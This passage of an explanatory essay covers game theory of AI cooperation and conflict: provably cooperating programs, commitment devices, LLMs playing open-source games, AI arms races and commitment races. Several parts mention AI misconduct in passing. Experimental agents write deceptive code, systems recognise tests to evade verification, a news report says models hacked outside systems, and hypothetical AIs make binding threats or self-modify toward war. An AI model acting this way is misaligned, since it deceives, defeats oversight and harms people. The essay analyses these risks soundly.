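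When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, both copies cooperate if *k* is large. This result is harder to see because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to create an endless regress that no proof of limited length could contain. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen, around 95% guessed that the proof search would fail and both programs would defect.

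The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Anyone who reads the code can prove that *if* there is a short enough proof that both copies cooperate, then both will cooperate, because each will find the proof. Löb's theorem shows that when a proof system can establish this kind of "if", it can also prove the statement itself. Leaving aside the limits on length, the argument has four steps:

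1. Construct a sentence, S, that means "if S has a proof, both copies cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves.
2. Suppose S has a proof. Checking that proof is routine, so there is also a proof that S has a proof. Combining this with S itself gives a proof that both copies cooperate.
3. If there is a proof that both copies cooperate, each copy finds it and cooperates. Together with step 2, this shows that if S has a proof, both copies cooperate.
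4. But this is exactly what S means, so S now has a proof. Therefore both copies cooperate.

The argument uses only the general fact that each copy will find any proof that is short enough. It never has to follow one copy's search inside the other's, so the regress never starts. Because the whole argument has a limited length, the copies find a proof of their own cooperation once *k* is large enough.

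Unlike the copy-checker, DupocBot cooperates with many programs whose code differs from its own, including one that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, the other will too". Cooperation is also possible when the programs' choices are partly random. In a version where each program cooperates with probability 0.95 after finding a proof that the other cooperates at least that often, both cooperate at least 90% of the time. But if an opponent's code is too tangled for DupocBot to prove anything about, DupocBot defects, even if the opponent would cooperate.

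Searching through texts in alphabetical order would take impossibly long for all but the shortest proofs. Critch and colleagues answer that the theorem holds whatever the search order. Programs that try a known proof of mutual cooperation first would finish in a fraction of a second.

### Why intuition is a poor guide

The same logic can produce defection. CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. If there is a proof that two CupodBots defect against each other, both find it and defect, so the four steps above show that they will defect. This happens even though CupodBot seems friendlier than DupocBot, since it cooperates by default and never exploits its opponent. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first replace policies like CupodBot's with policies like DupocBot's.

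They left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) settled the question. It proves that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the code of both programs also swaps the action each one takes. That swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot and vice versa, so the two must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

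Duclaux and colleagues also corrected a mistake by Critch and colleagues, who had designed a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect". Critch and colleagues stated that this program would cooperate with one that always cooperates, but when *k* is large it defects against everyone. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so any proof that the program will defect also proves the statement that makes it defect. The program is only a few lines long and its designers still misjudged what it would do, so making code readable is not enough to make its behaviour predictable.

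### What conditional commitments can achieve

Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't solve the problem of the indivisible prize. If each program randomises separately, the two sides will sometimes both fight and sometimes both give way. The best they can do on equal terms is for each to give way with probability 3/8, which is worth 3.125 to each side, compared with 5 for a binding coin toss.

Kalai and colleagues solve this problem with commitment devices, which could be programs, contracts or lawyers, that each respond to the device the other player chose. In the prize example, each device contains a plan ("toss for the prize"), a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback ("fight"). If the plans match, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the result as the coin toss. If the plans differ, both players use their fallbacks. Neither player can rig the toss, because the result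 is random as long as at least one of them picks their number at random. A player also gains nothing by naming a different plan, because that leads to a fight, which is worth only 2.

The general result is the *commitment folk theorem*. For any game with two players and a finite number of moves, there is a single set of devices whose equilibria include every outcome, including shared lotteries, that gives each player at least the payoff the other player could hold it down to. In the prize example, the players can reach any split of the average winnings from 2 and 8 to 8 and 2, along with less efficient outcomes. The devices are voluntary, so each player can ignore them and play the original game. The theorem of DiGiovanni and Clifton in the previous section extends this kind of result to players with private information.

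Lawyers can serve the same purpose in a divorce. Suppose each spouse hires either a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If the spouses face the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both do best to hire flexible lawyers. This works because the lawyers know each other's type, and AI systems would need some similar way to know how the other will behave.

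The theorem doesn't determine which of many possible outcomes the players will choose. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a property office with an unlimited supply of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. They think the parties will probably agree on a contract if they can talk first. Xiong (2018) proves in *Commitment Design* that a well-designed commitment protocol can always produce an efficient outcome. But somebody has to design the protocol and get both sides to use it, and an 8–2 split is as efficient as a 5–5 one. Parties that each insist on a different efficient outcome may still fight, as a later section discusses.

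### Language models as players

Until recently, program games were almost entirely theoretical. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can play them. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To check that the models were following the logic and not recognising famous strategies, the researchers repeated the test with comments removed and the strategies' names hidden, and again with every name in the code scrambled.

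The share of correct predictions was as follows, with every model reasoning step by step:

| Model | Original code | Strategy names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.1% | 78.4% | 72.2% |
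| Mistral Small (24B) | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Reasoning mattered a great deal. Without it, Mistral Small got only 40.2% of the original strategies right. Strategies that act partly at random were harder to predict.

Developers have since released much stronger models, so these scores understate what AI can do now. But averaging over a public library of strategies makes the task look safer than it is, because the people who wrote them weren't trying to fool a reader. A rival who plans to cheat can look for a program that the model will misread.

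In a second experiment, agents based on Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds each. Between stages, each agent could see its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some were told to do so without deception or exploitation, and some were allowed to deceive where it helped. The programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player.

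The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's previous program and sometimes copied parts of it. The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit weaknesses, and only they made much use of code meant to mislead. One of them wrote a program for the Coin Game that simulated the opponent's reply to each of its possible moves and chose the move with the best result. Deception wasn't especially successful, though, and the cooperative agents lost only moderately to opponents that exploited them.

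Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated populations in which the more successful types of agent became more common. In the Coin Game, the pure score-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

These results are weaker evidence for program equilibrium than they first appear. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple programs that respond to the opponent's earlier moves, such as variants of "do what the other did last time". Such strategies can support cooperation in a repeated game even if nobody can read code. The experiment shows that models can write and interpret strategic programs, but not whether reading code would let them cooperate in a single high-stakes encounter. In an earlier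 experiment by Hutter, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite, agents trained by trial and error failed to reach cooperative equilibria even though they were transparent to each other.

### Partly readable opponents

Real systems will rarely be fully transparent to their rivals. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which program it is facing, instead of the opponent's code. A cautious version of DupocBot adds up the probabilities of all the programs it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold, such as 80%. Unlike the original, this version can lose to a defector it mistakes for a cooperator.

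Their main theorem gives a condition under which partial information about an opponent's program is worthless. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. Then, if players don't randomise over programs, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma both sides defect. Testing a system from the outside fails in this way if the system can recognise the test.

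Duclaux and colleagues also calculated how eight simple programs interact, including DupocBot, CupodBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect. They measured transparency, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that its information removes. Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. With a threshold of 80% and information about how opponents behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it.

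Less cautious programs needed less transparency to cooperate. With a threshold of 50%, cooperation became possible at a transparency of 0.14 when the information concerned behaviour and 0.07 when it concerned the text of the code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. Some of these results assume an answer to an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs. If that answer is wrong, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single sharp threshold.

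The low thresholds are encouraging, but they come from a fixed set of eight programs. A real developer could write a ninth that differs from DupocBot by a single word and always defects. Information about the programs' text would barely distinguish the two, and the theorem covers what happens to cooperation if that information can't distinguish them at all.

### From short programs to neural networks

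The programs in these theorems are a few lines long, while an advanced AI system is a neural network with an enormous number of parameters. A rival that has the parameters can run the network, but can't tell what it will do just by reading them. Leskelä compares the problem to understanding the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Researchers have mapped the connections between them and still can't explain most of what the worm's nervous system does. Someone replying to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, another version of Leskelä's post, objects that researchers seem to know which neurons connect but not how strongly. With an artificial network, they would know both.

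The same reply is more optimistic about verification in general, and suggests that examining a network may be easier than hiding intentions in it. Another reply proposes that two networks could run copies of each other in invented scenarios, such as one where the copy has a chance to betray the other network. This test fails if the copies recognise it.

AI systems have become very good at finding proofs, which removes one obstacle to programs like DupocBot. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude models took about two months to write most of the roughly 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics behind Duclaux and colleagues' results. But those proofs are about tiny programs with exactly defined behaviour, and Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that much work remains before the theory can cover large neural networks.

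Systems could avoid the problem by negotiating through short programs, as the agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment did. The network that writes the program can stay opaque, because only the program acts. As with sealed hardware, this would work better for a promise to pay than for a promise not to attack.

### When credibility makes conflict worse

A system that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. Suppose a system could inflict a loss of 50 on a target, losing 5 itself, and demands 20 for not doing so. If it can't bind itself, the target knows that carrying out the threat would be pointless and refuses to pay, so the system has no reason to make the threat. Now suppose the system can install a device that automatically punishes refusal, and it threatens ten targets. Nine pay, and one refuses on principle. The system gains 175 overall, but punishing the one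 refusal destroys 55 that nobody would have lost without the device.

The ability to commit can do even more damage when both sides gain it. *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (2009) models leaders who stake their reputation at home on a demand, so that backing down would damage it. When both leaders do this to gain leverage, war becomes a possible equilibrium even though neither side has private information. This gives leaders a reason to negotiate in private. The model also suggests that some prizes are indivisible only because a leader has claimed they are to extract concessions.

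Leskelä gives a reason to expect that credibility will help cooperation more than it helps threats. Verifying a complicated commitment takes effort from both sides, and the target of a threat doesn't want to help. A kidnapper can't hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. The exception is a device simple enough for anyone to understand from the outside, such as a system that launches missiles automatically when its sensors detect an attack. Such devices suit destructive threats, but they are too crude to carry out a detailed trade agreement.

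The order in which AI systems gain these abilities could therefore matter a lot. If they can build simple automatic devices long before they can verify complex agreements, the first gains in credibility will mostly make threats more effective. The kind of arbitrator Leskelä describes could refuse to certify threats, but this wouldn't stop a system whose threat is simple enough to be credible without a certificate.

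## Shifting power and races between developers or states

A promise is hardest to trust when the side making it is about to grow much stronger. Suppose A and B have 100 to divide today and another 100 tomorrow. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on, and each side loses 10 by fighting. A would win a war today with probability 0.7. But B is growing, so A would win a war tomorrow with probability only 0.3. Both sides know all of this.

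Attacking today is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to A and 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 to B. To avoid a war, B could offer A the whole 100 today. But a war tomorrow would be worth only 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to A, so B will then offer 20 and A will have to take it. A attacks today because peace gives it at most 100 + 20 = 120, which is less than 130.

If B could bind itself to leave A 40 tomorrow, A would get 140 in total and B would get 60, which is better for both than war. Any binding promise between 30 and 50 would work. Without such a promise, B can't prevent war, because A would need 110 today and only 100 is available.

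Political scientists call this *preventive war*. Neither side in the example is spiteful, mistaken or secretive. By Fearon's standard, B's inability to bind itself, rather than its growth, explains the war. Powell finds the same mechanism behind pre-emptive attacks, in which one side strikes first because it fears the other is about to.

The size of the shift matters too. With these numbers, A attacks only if its chance of winning will fall below 0.4. If it fell only to 0.5, A could expect 40 tomorrow, and B could offer enough today to prevent an attack. The result also depends on B making the final offer tomorrow. If A made that offer, it could ask for 40, B would accept, and A would have no reason to attack.

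### Fear of a decisive AI advantage

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to the period before one state builds superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. A state that expects a rival to get there first may think its chance of winning any later dispute will fall almost to zero. In the example, A would then get nothing tomorrow. Even if B handed over everything today, A would attack if its present chance of winning were above 0.55. If B handed over only half, A would attack if that chance were above 0.3.

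Strategists call the feared outcome a *decisive strategic advantage*, which lets a state get its way in every area indefinitely. Fearon himself doubts that AI will provide one. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that nuclear-armed states will remain able to destroy one another. An attacker would have to disable almost every enemy weapon at once, using a plan it could never test in the real world. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its control systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a state with a far stronger economy and army could not safely invade such a rival.

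This argument prevents a war only if leaders believe it. In the same collection, Mueller points out that a state may attack because it thinks a rival is close to being able to launch a disarming first strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible. States may also misjudge who controls the technology. When DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's success as a sign of American state power. A government could therefore frighten other states through the work of companies it doesn't direct.

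### Signals of restraint

A leading state could try to convince its rivals that it would not use such an advantage to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this. It defines the feared act, *trampling*, as using AI to end another country's existence as an independent state.

In their model, state A is about to gain a decisive advantage. A is either restrained, in which case it gains nothing from trampling B, or aggressive. A knows which it is, while B knows only the odds. The game has three steps:

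1. A chooses whether to send a signal, and how costly to make it.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war.
3. If B holds back, A gains its advantage and decides whether to trample B.

Suppose each side loses 20 in a war, an aggressive A gains 100 from trampling B, and B loses 400 if trampled.

A could try to prove its good intentions by spending money it will never get back. This fails because an aggressive A would pay any amount that a restrained A would. A restrained A would pay up to 20 to avoid the war, while an aggressive A would pay up to 120 to avoid the war and take advantage of B later. Future costs that A must pay whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a base, fail for the same reason.

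A penalty that A incurs only if it breaks its word can work if it is at least 100, because then even an aggressive A has no reason to exploit B. Both kinds of A accept the penalty, so B still doesn't know which kind it faces, but it no longer needs to know. This kind of signal reveals A's intentions only in the unusual case where an aggressive A would rather fight immediately than hold an advantage it cannot use.

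A government that breaks a public promise usually damages its reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that this penalty would be large enough to deter the United States. American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary if the United States gained from it, and other countries would have little power to punish a state that dominated them.

The penalty could instead be a deposit that A recovers if it behaves. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. But a deposit that looks huge today might be trivial once AI has transformed the economy, and a state with a decisive advantage might take the chips back by force. If A can recover the deposit on a fixed date, it can also wait until then and attack.

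The most ambitious option is to make trampling impossible. Patell and Guest discuss AI systems that refuse to help with it, and weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Rivals would have to check that the limits work, that nobody can fool the weapons' sensors, and that no unrestricted systems exist elsewhere. The AI systems would also have to refuse to help build unrestricted successors.

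Intentions can also change. Patell and Guest calculate that B will attack if the chance that a restrained A later turns aggressive is greater than B's cost of war divided by its loss from trampling. In the example, that threshold is 20/400, or 5%. They conclude that such changes can undo even the reassurance from a penalty, but a penalty large enough to deter an aggressive A would also deter a newly aggressive government. Changing intentions matter when B relies on A's good character, or when a new government might value dominance at more than the penalty.

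With the same 5% threshold, even modest signals may help. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that A would get it first, and a 40% chance that A would then use it against B. The overall risk is 10%, so B attacks. If A's signals cut the 40% to 20%, the overall risk falls to 5% and B no longer gains from a war. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American AI systems should behave, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more say over a first strike. Some measures could backfire. For example, new rules for secret AI weapons might lead rivals to think that such weapons are close.

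### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that states rely on threats instead of trust. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state bids for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. Because every state expects this, none makes the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major AI powers are already in this position, since large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

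In the two-period example, suppose A can spend 10 on sabotage that stops B's growth and keeps A's chance of winning at 0.7. A war tomorrow would then be worth 60 to A instead of 20, so spending 10 gains A 40. A's threat of sabotage is credible without the binding devices from the previous section, because A would want to carry it out anyway. B therefore has little reason to start a project that A will cripple.

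For this to work, A has to notice the project in time and recognise its purpose. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, and that telling them apart would require access to a state's economic and military secrets. A could therefore miss a real bid for dominance or attack an ordinary commercial project. Hiding and hardening data centres, which Mueller lists among the ways to discourage an attack, would make both errors more likely.

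Mueller also describes a problem with attribution. A state can easily tell who launched a missile at it, but it may never learn who corrupted its software or killed its engineers. It then can't credibly threaten to retaliate, so covert sabotage becomes tempting even against projects that pose little danger. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive, a state that sabotages its rival would also risk a nuclear crisis to stop something less dangerous than it feared.

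Hendrycks and Khoja make a related claim that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility of building such trust deliberately. Trust-building and deterrence through sabotage may also depend on each other. Rivals have less reason to sabotage a state's AI if that state has credibly limited what it would do with it, and the possibility of sabotage gives the state a reason to accept those limits.

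### Races that sacrifice safety

Companies that compete to build advanced AI can harm everyone even if none of them attacks anyone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early model of this in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each firm has some level of capability and gives up speed to make its system safer. The fastest firm wins, but if there is a disaster, every firm gets nothing.

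Suppose one firm has a capability of 0.8 and the other 0.5, and each cares only about winning. A firm that chooses a safety level of 0.3 loses 0.3 in speed and has a 70% chance of disaster if it wins. The weaker firm drops all precautions to keep its speed at 0.5. The stronger firm can then win with a safety level of just under 0.3, so the chance of disaster is about 70%. If the weaker firm's capability were 0.7, the chance would be about 90%. Armstrong and colleagues found that more competitors and more hostility between them can increase the danger. Better information about one another's capabilities can also increase it, because firms that know they are close have a reason to cut safety further.

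*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for the firm that does so. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

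A small example shows how this works. Suppose AGI causes a catastrophe with probability 0.4, which costs each of two firms 100. Otherwise, the firm that builds it gains 50. If both race, each is equally likely to win:

| | Stop | Race |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 0, 0 | −40, −10 |
| **Race** | −10, −40 | −25, −25 |

If its rival races, a firm loses 25 on average by racing and 40 by stopping, so it races. But if its rival stops, it would rather stop too. Stopping together is therefore an equilibrium, unlike in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each firm's difficulty is being sure that the other will stop. If the chance of catastrophe were only 0.2, each firm would do better by racing whatever the other did, so a greater danger can make restraint easier to sustain.

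Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that several policies can help in some circumstances:

- **Consolidation** leaves fewer firms, which then put a larger share of their resources into safety.
- **Commitment devices** let a firm bind itself to a slower and safer approach. Its competitors should respond by slowing down too, which can leave all of them better off.
- **Public entry** means that a government starts its own cautious project. This offers a safer route to AGI and can encourage private firms to take more care.

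Giving each firm more computing power or other resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical market size, it also makes a catastrophe less likely when AGI arrives, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above that size, it makes a catastrophe more likely. A government that restricts chips in a market with few firms could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous.

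These results may help explain why the heads of AI companies call for regulation while spending billions on development. Common rules would relieve the pressure on them to cut safety. Critics suspect that the rules would mainly protect established firms and their profits, and both explanations could be true. Consolidation might also raise tensions with China, which could see a merger that eased the race between American companies as a bid for decisive advantage.

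### Whether rivals can stop together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why such an agreement is hard to reach. In its model, two firms keep developing until they choose to stop for good, and a disaster would end both firms' profits.

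If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, there is a limit to how far they will race. A firm that reaches the limit can stop, knowing that its rival will see this and stop too. If firms are too slow to detect that a rival has stopped, racing forever can become an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. The same happens if each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until the other has stopped instead of stopping straight away.

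This model concerns different information from Armstrong and colleagues' model, which is why its result seems to contradict their finding that information is dangerous. In their model, firms choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to hurry. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can see what their rivals do and respond. Inspectors would therefore do more good by confirming that a rival has slowed down than by reporting how far ahead it is.

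*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can pause and restart while safety research catches up. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. Both are equilibria at intermediate risk, and only restraint is at high risk. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm that can conceal its latest system can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

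*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about danger. In its model, when the risk of catastrophe is higher, firms rush to deploy AI at an expected loss under a wider range of conditions. The conclusions differ because this model assumes a large prize for the winner and little for anyone else, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's models a firm that pauses keeps earning profits. If followers face certain ruin, a small chance of surviving as the leader is the better option. Believing that the winner will gain a decisive advantage therefore makes restraint harder for companies as well as states. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that hopes for a safety treaty seemed "fanciful".

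Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much racing might raise the risk of catastrophe. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, set at the pace that best serves the companies' joint interests, would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%. If only one company adopts that pace, the others slow down only partly, which achieves much less.

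The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from an outside scenario, so the estimated size of the gap is only as reliable as that scenario. In Gan's model, the race for commercial leadership accounts for most of the gap. The model implies that companies would slow to the common pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, because none could then get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research secret, and foreign rivals could use what they do publish.

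In September 2026, Amodei publicly called for slower development. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for four layers of safety controls and audits. President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development, and Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched a range of more autonomous products the same day. The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's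 models began hacking outside systems. A leaked Anthropic prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its own stock market listing until it could make confident decisions about safety.

### What haste leaves undone

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety, so a race takes time and resources away from safety research. The same pressure applies to the methods in the previous two sections (sealed hardware, goals that a rival can inspect and programs that can make binding promises), which take work but don't make a system more capable. A developer in a close race therefore gains by leaving them until later. It may also gain by making commitments before its rivals do, which the next section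 discusses.

Some of this work may take longer than a race would last. One proposal is chips that enforce agreed limits on what AI systems can do, which would help a state prove its restraint. Its designers estimated in 2025 that the technology might still need "several years". In Gan's scenario, a race would be over in 18 months, with half of the progress in the last three months. A common limit might allow enough time to finish the chips.

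Extra computing power for safety research is a poor substitute for extra time. Gan calculates that if all three companies raised the share of their computing power that goes to safety research from 5% to 25% but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. Inspectors checking a rival's system would probably also be short of time, since they can't examine it before it exists and may have only weeks before its successor replaces it.

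In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether speed is dangerous. Kreps argues that the riskiest time is a long, ambiguous period in which states can't tell what their rivals have, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Brundage replies in effect that companies are already cutting corners and that the damage will grow as AI becomes more capable. Kreps is right that uncertainty can cause wars, but a fast race reduces it only if states can see what their rivals are building. A developer in a hurry has little time to make its systems easy to inspect and good reason to keep its progress secret.

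## Incompatible demands and the race to commit first

Two AI systems can end up in conflict even if they know each other's strengths, costs and goals and can make any promise binding. Suppose they have 100 to divide, and each submits a binding claim to either 40 or 60 without seeing the other's. If both claim 60, the total exceeds 100 and both get nothing. Otherwise, each gets what it claimed.

Each system thinks the other will claim 40 with probability 0.7 and 60 with probability 0.3. Claiming 60 is then worth 0.7 × 60 = 42 on average, while claiming 40 is worth 40 because it is compatible with either claim. Both systems therefore claim 60 and get nothing. With the same beliefs, they would still have claimed 60 if they could also have claimed 50, because a claim of 50 also clashes with a claim of 60 and so is worth only 0.7 × 50 = 35.

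These are *incompatible demands*, commitments to claim shares that add up to more than there is to divide. Each system had to guess what the other would claim, even though neither lied or misjudged the other's strength. Claiming 60 is the better bet whenever the other system is more than two-thirds likely to make a modest claim.

Economists have disagreed about such games since the 1950s. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) describes how John Nash used a game of simultaneous demands to support his theory that rational bargainers reach an efficient deal. Thomas Schelling argued that one side can force the other to concede by making a binding demand, but that both risk deadlock if they bind themselves without knowing each other's choice. If the players can claim any amount, every pair of claims that adds up to exactly 100 is an equilibrium, so they cannot work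 out which pair to aim for from equilibrium theory alone.

Conditional commitments seem to offer a way out. Suppose a system can submit a flexible device, which settles for 40 if the other side has bound itself to 60 and splits evenly with another flexible device. It can also submit a rigid device, which claims 60 whatever happens:

| | Flexible | Rigid |
|---|---|---|
| **Flexible** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
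| **Rigid** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken. The rigid device is now the better choice only if the other side is flexible with probability above 0.8, so flexibility makes conflict less likely but still possible. Flexibility also makes a system easier to exploit. A rival that is sure the system will back down in a clash can commit to demanding 60, or 99 if the system would settle for 1.

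DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, contrasts the problem of incompatible demands with the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both sides can agree to aim for mutual cooperation and can reach it by using programs that read each other. When each side prefers a different efficient outcome, greater capability doesn't obviously help, because the obstacle is another agent that may be just as capable.

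### Why it pays to commit early

If one system could bind itself to claiming 60 and show this to the other before the other made its claim, the other would do best to claim 40. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) uses the term *commitment race* for situations like this, in which each party gains by binding itself before the others do.

An agent that chooses only by the expected consequences of its actions gives in to a credible threat if it expects resisting to be worse. It also makes threats when it expects the victim to give in. Kokotajlo describes such agents as both cowards and bullies. Concern for reputation can restrain them, since a child who hands over lunch money today may face the same bully tomorrow. But when the stakes of a single encounter are high enough, reputation may not matter much.

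Committing "first" here mainly means committing before learning what the rival has committed to, rather than committing earlier in time. An agent that studies its rival before committing may discover that the rival has already bound itself, and then its best response is to comply. If it commits without looking, the rival's demand can't influence its choice. Each agent therefore has a reason to bind itself while it knows little about the other, even though both would make better commitments if they waited and learned more.

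Committing too hastily can lock in a disaster. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about this problem and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. Their definitions of bullying differ slightly, so when they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable request as an attack, and they go to war. Kokotajlo also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately couldn't bind herself to do it.

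Even an unreliable way to commit can start a race. Suppose two sides are dividing 100, and each can try to bind itself to a claim of 90, with a half chance of success. If only one succeeds, the other takes the remaining 10. If neither succeeds, they split evenly, and if both succeed, they get nothing. When the other side tries, a side averages 37.5 by trying and 30 by not trying. When the other side doesn't try, it averages 70 by trying and 50 by not trying. Both sides therefore try. One time in four they end up with nothing, and each averages 37.5 instead of the 50 it would have received if neither had tried.

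Kokotajlo tentatively suggested that AI systems may be more likely than people to destroy each other through commitment races, which people seldom do. Software may be able to bind itself by editing its own code, while most people can't make a lifelong commitment at will. Some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against, and some may not expect to meet other powerful agents who would remember their behavior. Even people make brutal threats and fight costly wars where no government keeps order. Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

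*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, argues that a capable agent is under no real pressure to rush. The agent only has to decide before it learns the others' commitments by simulating them, and before its own deliberations become too long for anyone else to simulate.

This is a good answer to the worry about hasty commitments, at least for superintelligent agents that can think for as long as they like before they look at one another. It doesn't solve the demand game, where the two systems could think for a century, still hold the belief of 0.7, and both claim 60. It also doesn't cover less capable early systems whose developers are under pressure to deploy them.

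### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk and decision theory, has proposed a way to discourage unfair demands without always fighting over them. It is easiest to see in the *ultimatum game*, where one player proposes how to split 100 and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing.

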